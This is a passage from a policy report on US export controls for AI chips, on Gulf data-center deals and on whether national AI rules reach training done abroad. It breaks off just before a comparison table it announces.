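Congress had started on a remedy before Kimi K3 appeared. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the main export control law, from 2018, to treat using controlled chips over a network like exporting them and give BIS clear authority over both. The Senate was still considering it in August. By November lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

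The Commerce Department was less eager. It had drafted and shelved its own rules, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the department. A few days after the post, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries smugglers used to move chips into China. They also began listing the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, which was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was legal.

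Chinese companies expected the gap to close. In early November a scandal broke over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity and other companies had contacted data center operators. Smaller developers were considering the same. Four days after that report, the government announced a new rule.

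### What the November rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data center abroad needs a BIS license if they know the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

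Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule reaches chips that have already left the factory because it also applies to an "in-country transfer", which includes a change in what the chips are used for. If an operator in Johor buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Beijing developer, it then needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved and whether or not it took part in the original export.

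Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

Separately, the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A few invented cases show how the two parts fit together:

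| Where the chips go | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| A Microsoft data center in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but the seller files monthly reports |
| A Norwegian company that rents 5,000 H100s to a Beijing developer | Yes, because the customer is Chinese |
| A Norwegian company that rents 5,000 H100s to the developer's Singapore subsidiary | Yes, because the parent is Chinese |
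| A Norwegian company that rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in total | No, because this is below the threshold |

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It also tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in the countries concerned, which makes it harder for those designers to order chips.

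The new rule also deletes most of the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that would have put some models' parameters under export control. It has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's condition on training very large models abroad. A Chinese company needs the operator to have a license whether it is training a model or only answering users' questions, but an American company can train any model in Malaysia.

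### How small is the threshold?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure behind the Diffusion Rule's quotas. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 300 Blackwell chips, or a little over four racks of 72. A site of that size uses roughly a megawatt.

According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allows each buyer up to 26.9 million units per year, more than twice the new threshold. The table lists both figures alongside the cluster sizes discussed earlier.

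| | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the November rule | 12 million | 758 |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule, basic quota for a country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips | 1.4 billion | 87,500 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 4.4 billion | 280,000 |

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would take about 53 years to repeat the Grok 4 run. A government that wanted to stop only frontier training could set the limit a hundred times higher and still catch every serious attempt. The low limit makes sense if the aim is to restrict the total computing available to Chinese companies, including for experiments and services that need no more than a few thousand chips. Garcia Herrero concludes that the rule covers almost any AI data center.

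### Can the United States enforce it?

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of many operators. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work as one system, together. A developer would need about 115 separate sites to assemble the 87,500-chip equivalent without a license, and sites connected well enough for frontier training might well count as linked. Splitting would work better for experiments, which can run independently.

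The license requirement applies when sellers and operators have "knowledge" of the Chinese customer, but a developer can conceal its identity by using a shell company or a local reseller. Satellite images can't show who the customer is, so investigators would need contracts, payment records and help from the host state, or an informant.

The extent of BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. Before the rule appeared, Stanciuc reported doubts about whether an agency with powers over physical goods could regulate cloud computing at all, which is why the House had passed its bill. The new rule avoids some of this problem by regulating the chips' export and intended use rather than the network connection itself. But BIS also used the rule to make statements about whether earlier rentals had been legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable", and an operator that believed it was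 following the law in 2025 has good reason to contest them.

The government's own account of the rule suggests some disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The officials who must now enforce the rule work for a department that had shelved similar ones. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and companies are likely to ask for a higher threshold.

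Even with perfect enforcement, Chinese developers could still buy smuggled chips at a steep premium or use Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely in China. Chinese chips are still slower than Nvidia's and have weaker software, but every restriction on Nvidia's chips gives developers more reason to use Chinese ones anyway.

### What it did to the host states

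Southeast Asian governments did not object to Chinese companies training models in the region. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes how they wanted data centers from both the United States and China and tried to avoid choosing between them. American pressure made this difficult well before November. In May 2026, US authorities alleged that a Bangkok firm with ties to Thailand's national AI program had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

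Three days before the rule was announced, bankers said that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Lenders didn't need to know what the rule would require, because a data center without chips can't earn the money to repay a loan. Projects that depend on Chinese customers are the most exposed, while Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips for their own sites.

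Malaysia responded that it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Governments in the region have strong reasons to cooperate, since the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, further license requirements and placing companies on a trade blacklist.

### How close is the parallel with medicine?

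Training moved abroad quickly after the United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. About three years later, two of China's largest technology companies were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The cost and time needed to build data centers didn't prevent this, because the companies rented data centers that others had built.

But Chinese developers trained models abroad because hardware was scarce at home. Their own government had not forbidden the training, and it defended them when the US government complained, so this isn't quite regulatory arbitrage. A closer medical comparison would be patients who travel because a foreign embargo keeps a drug out of their hospitals.

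Unlike Alibaba, an American developer that left the country to avoid a safety law would already have the chips at home, and would need its own government's permission to send more of them abroad. Washington could also prosecute its executives, which it can't easily do to Alibaba's. The Chinese case shows that developers can work well on foreign machines and will do so when they have enough to gain. It offers little evidence about whether they could do it if both their home government and the country that controls the chips objected.

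Malaysia was about as permissive in December 2026 as it had been a year earlier, yet training there had become much harder for a Chinese company because the United States, the supplier country, had changed its policy. This is the strongest evidence in this case against the expectation that forbidden training will move to the most permissive country. However, the United States took a year after the *Financial Times* report to introduce the November rule, and Chinese developers kept training throughout. A license requirement can stop future training runs, but it can't recall a finished model such as Kimi K3, which anyone can now download.

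## What do the Gulf data-center deals show?

Until November 2026, Malaysian data centers could buy Nvidia's chips without an American license and rent them to Chinese developers. The Gulf states needed a license, so they negotiated with Washington first. Their deals show that a foreign country can build a very large AI site in about eighteen months if the United States agrees to supply the chips. The deals are weak evidence that developers would move abroad to avoid a safety law, because no American law limited frontier training when the governments made them, and there were many other reasons to build in the Gulf.

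### From Abu Dhabi to Doha

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments announced the biggest project, a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would help run it. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the cluster meant for OpenAI. OpenAI expected 200 megawatts to be working in 2026, according to its *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

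The announcement did not include permission to import the chips. Washington had blocked large exports of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The first big approvals came on 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips.

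Hours before the approval, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, far more than were approved (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). During a Saudi visit to Washington that week, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would develop with Humain. The analyst firm TrendForce, cited in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, estimates that a server rack of 72 GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts, a third of Stargate UAE's first stage and about a seventh of the xAI plan.

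On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the United Arab Emirates. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and the related company Core42 import advanced AI chips without a license. The rule also covers Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that BIS still has to approve each recipient by name and that everyone else still needs a license, although some news reports gave the impression that licensing had ended for the whole country.

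The largest single chip deal followed on 23 November 2026. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised licenses for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. If all 300,000 were Blackwells, they would equal 750,000 H100s, fifteen times the basic quota that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given each Gulf state.

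### How much of it is running?

Judging by the public record, the Gulf data-center deals show very little. The table lists separately what companies and governments have announced, what the US government has licensed, and what is operating.

| | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025; no license needed for approved recipients since July 2026 | First shipment in May 2026, size not public | Nothing at Stargate UAE by mid-November 2026 |
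| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain; 500 MW with xAI | 35,000 chips for Humain | Some AMD chips; Nvidia total not public | Some AMD chips |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips through 2028 | Washington has agreed to authorize them | – | – |

The Emirati ambassador to Washington announced the May shipment. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reports that more deliveries were due in the following months. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* links the chips to G42 and Stargate UAE but doesn't say how many were delivered. The chips arrived a year after the campus announcement and six months after the export approval. The campus had no finished buildings then, so the chips may have gone somewhere else first.

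The first two buildings were finished by 8 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They are meant to provide the first 200 megawatts, but the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the two buildings will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has. Epoch's latest satellite image is from November 2025, so outsiders have had to rely heavily on company announcements for the past year.

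Builders began clearing the land in June 2025, which makes it eighteen months from bare ground to finished buildings, as fast as many American sites of this size. This shows that a small country can bring in the contractors, equipment and money for such a project, though nobody has yet shown that the site works.

Saudi Arabia is further behind its own announcements. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia scheduled the deployment of about 27,000 chips, less than 5% of the 600,000 Humain had talked about. The chips will use up to 84 megawatts, and the large deployments start only in mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a separate venture of Humain, AMD and Cisco that is already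 serving customers and plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Builders have also started work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

None of the announcements or approvals for these projects mentions a leading model trained in the Gulf. Developers seldom disclose where they train, so one could have been trained there, but the dates make that unlikely. Stargate UAE had no chips running in mid-November 2026. If all 35,000 of G42's licensed chips had arrived in late May and been put to use immediately, they could have finished a training run the size of Grok 4's in early November. By then, a frontier run would have been roughly ten times larger.

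### What the war damaged

Soon after the war started in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

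Those were cloud sites, separate from the new campus. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map showing it near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes the threat but no strike on the site.

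The war has changed the plan for the rest of the campus. Four people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the 5 gigawatts will now probably be spread across the country instead of filling one site. Officials are considering underground buildings and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, and the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

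Stargate UAE's first stage is late, but the war may not be the reason. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave a target of the third quarter of 2026, but the buildings were still entering commissioning in December. Epoch AI reports that the same builder's data center in Ajman was delayed by more than a year, to December 2026. That project had therefore already missed its original date when the war began.

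Spreading the campus out would make it less useful for training, which needs very fast links between chips, but scattered sites could still be used to answer users' questions. The war also weakens one of the Gulf's main attractions. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for countries that had sold themselves as safe havens. Lenders will want to know who is defending a gigawatt site there before they put $30 billion into building it.

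### What Washington gets in return

The American conditions mostly concern who controls the chips, and where Gulf money goes.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. The campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In Qatar, American companies will operate the sites that receive two-thirds of the chips.

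Under the Qatari deal, operators must also follow rules on physical access to the chips, remote access, and identifying customers. BIS is to monitor compliance, and it already has an export control officer in the UAE. The licenses for G42 and Humain came with security and reporting requirements too.

The UAE also promised to match its AI construction at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, and it reaffirmed that promise in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). In November 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) had linked the chips to Emirati money by welcoming the approval and listing investments in American data centers, energy and chip factories. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as well, which makes it harder to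 turn to Huawei if American supplies stop.

The most unusual condition concerns G42's nationality. Its right to import chips without a license expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must reapply to keep it. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become American, with mainly American owners, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. G42 would be accepting American regulation because it values chips more than avoiding that regulation, whereas companies usually change nationality to escape a strict country's law.

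The published terms do not limit what anyone may train, and they include no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's condition on the largest closed models. QAI could use its 100,000 chips for a frontier training run if its customers and security passed inspection.

The July rule is even more permissive for American developers. Its list of approved companies includes four of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, all but Anthropic. If Congress limited large training runs inside the United States, those four would be among the companies most likely to want to leave, and they could send more chips to the UAE without asking BIS for permission, unless the new law or BIS stopped them.

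BIS could withdraw that permission quickly. Export control rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment period, and this one took effect the day it became public. A later rule could remove a company's name just as fast, but it would affect only future shipments, and by then the companies might have a gigawatt of chips installed.

### Do the deals strengthen Washington's hand?

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued from the beginning in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the deals reinforce America's lead and give it more computing power to draw on. They acknowledged real concerns about diversion and misuse but thought the United States could address all of them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses access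 to chips to build alliances.

Some critics worry about security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the UAE's help against Iran does not prove it can keep a data center secure. Others object to putting so much advanced computing power outside the United States. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, pointed to financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, and suggested the deal might be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest.

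The disagreement is partly about timing. A Gulf government that wants chips has to satisfy Washington before they are delivered, and each shipment reduces that pressure. BIS can also attach conditions to a license for a particular shipment, but it can't do this when it lets a company import without a license. On paper, G42 could now pass its chips to the Emirati defense ministry without a license, since both are approved recipients, although BIS's separate rules on dangerous uses and blacklisted users would still apply.

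However, Gulf governments keep wanting newer chips, which gives Washington new leverage over them every year or so. Their investments in the United States also give Washington leverage. Emirati direct investment there is over $1 trillion, according to the July rule, and American authorities could freeze some of it in a serious dispute.

Whether Washington would use these powers is harder to predict. It relies on the UAE for bases, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the country's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. BIS explained the July rule partly as recognition of Emirati support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A government that rewards an ally with chips is unlikely to cut off that ally's supply months later because of a model being trained there.

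Congress may try to tighten the terms. Hancock reports that lawmakers used the turmoil at Nvidia in November to press for several chip-control bills. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told her he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to who ends up using the chips.

### If a host state took the chips

Suppose a Gulf government ordered the American operators out and kept the hardware. The training-time formula can estimate roughly how long its training runs would take. The table assumes 40% utilization and that all the chips listed in each row work as one machine. The first results column is for a run the size of Grok 4's, and the second is for one ten times larger, about where the growth trend puts the frontier in December 2026.

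| Chips | Days for 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Days for 5×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval of November 2025 (35,000 Blackwells) | 165 | 1,650 |
| QAI's share of the Qatari deal (100,000) | 58 | 580 |
| Stargate UAE's first 200 MW (253,000 H100-equivalents) | 58 | 580 |
| American-operated sites in Qatar (200,000) | 29 | 290 |
| The whole Qatari deal (300,000) | 19 | 190 |
| Stargate UAE when complete (2,021,000 H100-equivalents) | 7 | 72 |

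The Qatari rows assume Blackwells because the Commerce Department has not said which chips it will license. Chips delivered in 2028 will probably be faster. But Qatar will receive the chips over two years and at several sites, so it may never have 300,000 that can work together.

Stargate UAE will not reach the full capacity shown in the table until about January 2028, and frontier training runs will have grown by then. A run of 2×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the LessWrong estimate for the largest models of 2028, would take the completed site about 290 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest runs could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if growth continues, more than the whole site would hold.

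A state that seized the hardware would still lack several things:

- Staff. The engineers who know how to run the cluster work for American companies, which would tell them to leave.
- Training methods. Chips do not come with a leading developer's code, data or experience of what goes wrong in a large run.
- Software support. Nvidia could refuse to fix faults or provide updates, though software already on the machines would probably keep working.
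- Spare parts. Chips, cables and power supplies fail all the time in a large cluster.
- New chips. The seized ones would fall behind the frontier within a year or two.

The lack of spare parts would do limited harm at first. If one chip in ten failed each year and none could be replaced, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,600 during a 58-day run. The state could finish that run and probably several more. Staff and training methods would be the bigger problem, because Gulf states would have to hire people with rare skills just after expelling the companies that employ them.

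A data center that serves users also stores copies of finished models. A host state that seized the data center and managed to copy one would have a leading model without training anything. This is the part of a seizure that could benefit the state immediately, though encryption and other security measures might prevent it.

Seizure is unlikely, since a Gulf state would lose its reputation with investors, its supply of chips and possibly American military protection. A more relevant case for relocation is a developer that might want to train in the Gulf in defiance of an American law, with the host state's approval. The developer would bring its own staff, code and data, so the only remaining problems would be getting parts, software support and new chips, and these would take time to have an effect. With the completed Stargate UAE, such a developer could manage a run or two near the frontier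 before the hardware became seriously outdated.

The developer would then be defying its own government as well as losing its suppliers. American law could still reach its executives, bank accounts and offices at home, unless they had all moved too.

### Why build in the Gulf?

The Gulf deals differ from Zhang's move to Mexico, which he made because American rules stood in his way. The American government negotiated the deals, and the president attended the unveiling of the campus. A similar case would be a developer moving training to the Gulf to escape a restriction at home, probably over its own government's objections.

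Energy is one reason to build in the Gulf. The Abu Dhabi campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, while American developers often wait years for a grid connection. But the UAE's supply is also limited. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Gulf governments also have money to spend and want an industry to succeed oil. Saudi firms hope to sell computing power abroad, as the kingdom sells oil. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes one such company, DataVolt, which is trying to shorten the construction time of a $1 billion data center. For an American developer, a state-backed partner solves much of the problem of financing a foreign site. Microsoft is investing $15.2 billion in the UAE and planned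 to add 200 megawatts there by the end of 2026, according to figures compiled by the events company Informa Connect.

Another reason to build data centers in the Gulf is to be near customers, which suggests they are for inference. The 2025 announcement stressed that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, so data centers there can answer users quickly. Distance from users doesn't matter for training. OpenAI's statement on Stargate UAE discusses serving governments, hospitals and schools and never mentions training models.

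But a developer can later use a site for something other than its original purpose, because the chips that answer users can also train models. Johor's data centers began as overflow from Singapore, and within a few years Chinese companies were training models in Malaysia. Developers could similarly start training at a large Gulf site if the United States restricted training after the site was running. Some people in the region already see American policy as a possible source of business. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggested in November that uncertainty in Washington could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

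## Can a country's rules follow its AI companies abroad?

A country's rules can apply to its AI companies abroad if lawmakers write them that way. A government can regulate what happens on its territory, what its own companies do anywhere in the world, or what anyone sells in its market. A developer that moves a training run to Abu Dhabi escapes rules that cover only training within its home country, but it usually remains bound by rules based on its nationality and on where it sells its products.

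### Place, company and market

Suppose an American developer has its offices in San Francisco, trains its next model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Europe and America. The United States wants to stop the training of models above a certain size, and Congress could draft the law in several ways:

| Wording of the law | What it attaches to | Does training in Abu Dhabi break it? | How the developer could still escape |
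|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train such a model in the United States | Place | No | It already has |
| No American company may train such a model anywhere | Company | Yes | Become a foreign company |
| Nobody may sell such a model in the United States | Market | No, but selling the model in America does | Give up American customers, or keep the model for itself |

Europe could also pass the market version, and it would apply to this developer in the same way, even though the developer is American and the chips are in the Gulf.

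The FDA's letter to John Zhang relied mainly on where the conduct took place, since it dealt with laboratory work, an export and advertising in New York. Rules about what can be sold in a country are of little use in such medical cases, because the patient comes home with a pregnancy or a child, and no decent government would turn either away at the border. Such rules can apply to an AI model because it is a product, and a government can forbid its sale.

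Rules that follow companies abroad are common in other fields. Since 1977 American law has barred American companies from bribing foreign officials anywhere, and BIS's chip rules depend partly on where a buyer has its headquarters. The obvious way for a company to escape such rules is to change nationality, but American tax law has limited that option since 2004. If a company moves its legal home abroad but its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it, the tax authorities generally still treat it as American. Congress could copy that test in a law on AI training. A company would then need new owners to escape the law, and probably new executives too if the law also bound American citizens.

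### How foreign training defeated a copyright claim

The best example of a developer escaping a rule that applies only within a country's borders is a copyright case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs without permission or payment to train the model.

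British copyright law covers copying done in Britain, and Stability AI's model was trained on computers elsewhere. McDonagh (2026) explains in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* that Getty's main claim could not succeed for this reason, even though Stability is a British company with developers in Britain. Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, later insisted that her order record this so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on the claim. English courts have therefore still not decided whether training on copyrighted work without a license is legal in Britain.

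Getty also argued that British law applied to Stable Diffusion wherever it was trained, because people in Britain could download it. The law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty claimed that the model itself was such a copy. In November 2025 the judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can count as an imported article. But she rejected Getty's claim, holding that an infringing copy must at some point have contained the work. Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store Getty's pictures.

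If Getty had won on that point, any generative model trained on unlicensed work could have infringed copyright when someone in Britain downloaded it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted. Developers who wanted British users would then have gained nothing by training abroad. A week after the ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. European judges therefore disagree about whether a model contains copies of the work it was trained on.

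Judge Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question, calling it novel and important. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty asks the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to hold Stability liable. The abandoned training claim is not part of the appeal.

Getty won a small part of its case at trial. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with something like a Getty watermark, and the judge found that a few examples infringed Getty's trademarks. She held Stability responsible, not the users who had typed the prompts. Training the model abroad was no defense to the trademark claim, because that claim concerned pictures that reached people in Britain.

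Stability may not have trained abroad to avoid British law, since most of the large clusters were in other countries. But the case shows that training abroad can put a developer outside a rule that depends on where training happens, even when its company and staff stay at home.

### Selling in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most important market rule for AI. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The American developer in the example has to appoint a representative in the EU, write technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy on European copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about fifty times that much. The developer of such a model also has to test it, reduce serious risks, report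 serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act's preamble addresses the problem that defeated Getty, stating that a provider selling in the EU should follow the copyright requirement wherever the training took place. A preamble guides how courts read a law but does not create duties by itself, so lawyers disagree about how much legal effect this sentence has.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it has no power over the data center in Abu Dhabi, and if the developer doesn't sell the model in Europe, it can train whatever it likes there without breaking the Act.

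### What California and New York regulate

California's SB 53 applies mainly to the developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. The definition doesn't mention location, so a manager in San Francisco who starts a training run in Abu Dhabi has initiated it just as if the chips were in Fresno.

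A rule that applied only to training inside California would have covered very little, because the largest American sites compared earlier, Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle, are all in other states. California was already regulating companies that train elsewhere, and for this purpose training in the Gulf differs from training in Texas only in distance.

Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', is above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

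New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds but also requires a connection to the state. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The developer in the example is covered as soon as it offers the model to New Yorkers, but not if it stays out of New York completely.

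That limit may help New York's law survive in court. The US Constitution restricts how far one state can burden trade with other states, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no similar limit and suggests that the limit could make New York's law easier to defend. California could still struggle to apply SB 53 to a developer with no staff, office or customers in the state, even if the law's definition covers that developer.

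Few developers would give up the New York market to avoid these duties. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the state's economic weight should help make the law a standard that companies also follow elsewhere.

### The "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026 President Trump proposed penalizing American companies that build data centers abroad. He first said the government would not allow it, then said companies could do it but would face "a tremendous tax" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he had not yet told his own officials. His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", and he said he would not let a proposed data center in Finland go ahead.

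Such a tax would apply to companies that build data centers abroad. It would cover most of the firms that could pay for a frontier site. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as already having data centers in other countries. Even a 10% tax on a $35 billion site would be $3.5 billion, five times the estimated $700 million cost of a Grok 4-sized training run. But the tax might miss companies that rent data centers abroad instead of building them, such as OpenAI at Stargate UAE.

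Trump gave no rate, date or legal basis for the proposed tax. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that companies often need foreign sites for reliability, fast responses, or compliance with laws that require data to stay in a particular country. No bill or executive order imposing the tax seems to have followed by early December.

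Three days later, the Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction by announcing the Qatari chip deal, which sends most of the chips to data centers that American companies will operate. The two announcements could be consistent. Trump said he was worried about China, and the Qatari deal gives Washington a say over who uses the chips. An American company could also operate a data center that a Qatari company had built. But neither announcement distinguishes between building a data center and operating one, and a developer planning a site in Doha could not tell from them whether it would get a license, have to pay a tax, or both.

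In the United States, voters in 13 states favored limiting data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures in 2026, Bragg reports. At the same press conference, Trump urged communities to take the companies' money, "but don't shut them off", according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). If towns refuse new sites and the federal government taxes foreign ones, developers may have to build less or pay reluctant towns much more.

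### Is any current rule worth fleeing?

A country's rules probably can't follow its AI companies abroad. The table compares the cost of the $700 million training run with the most a developer might have to pay under existing laws and under one proposal.

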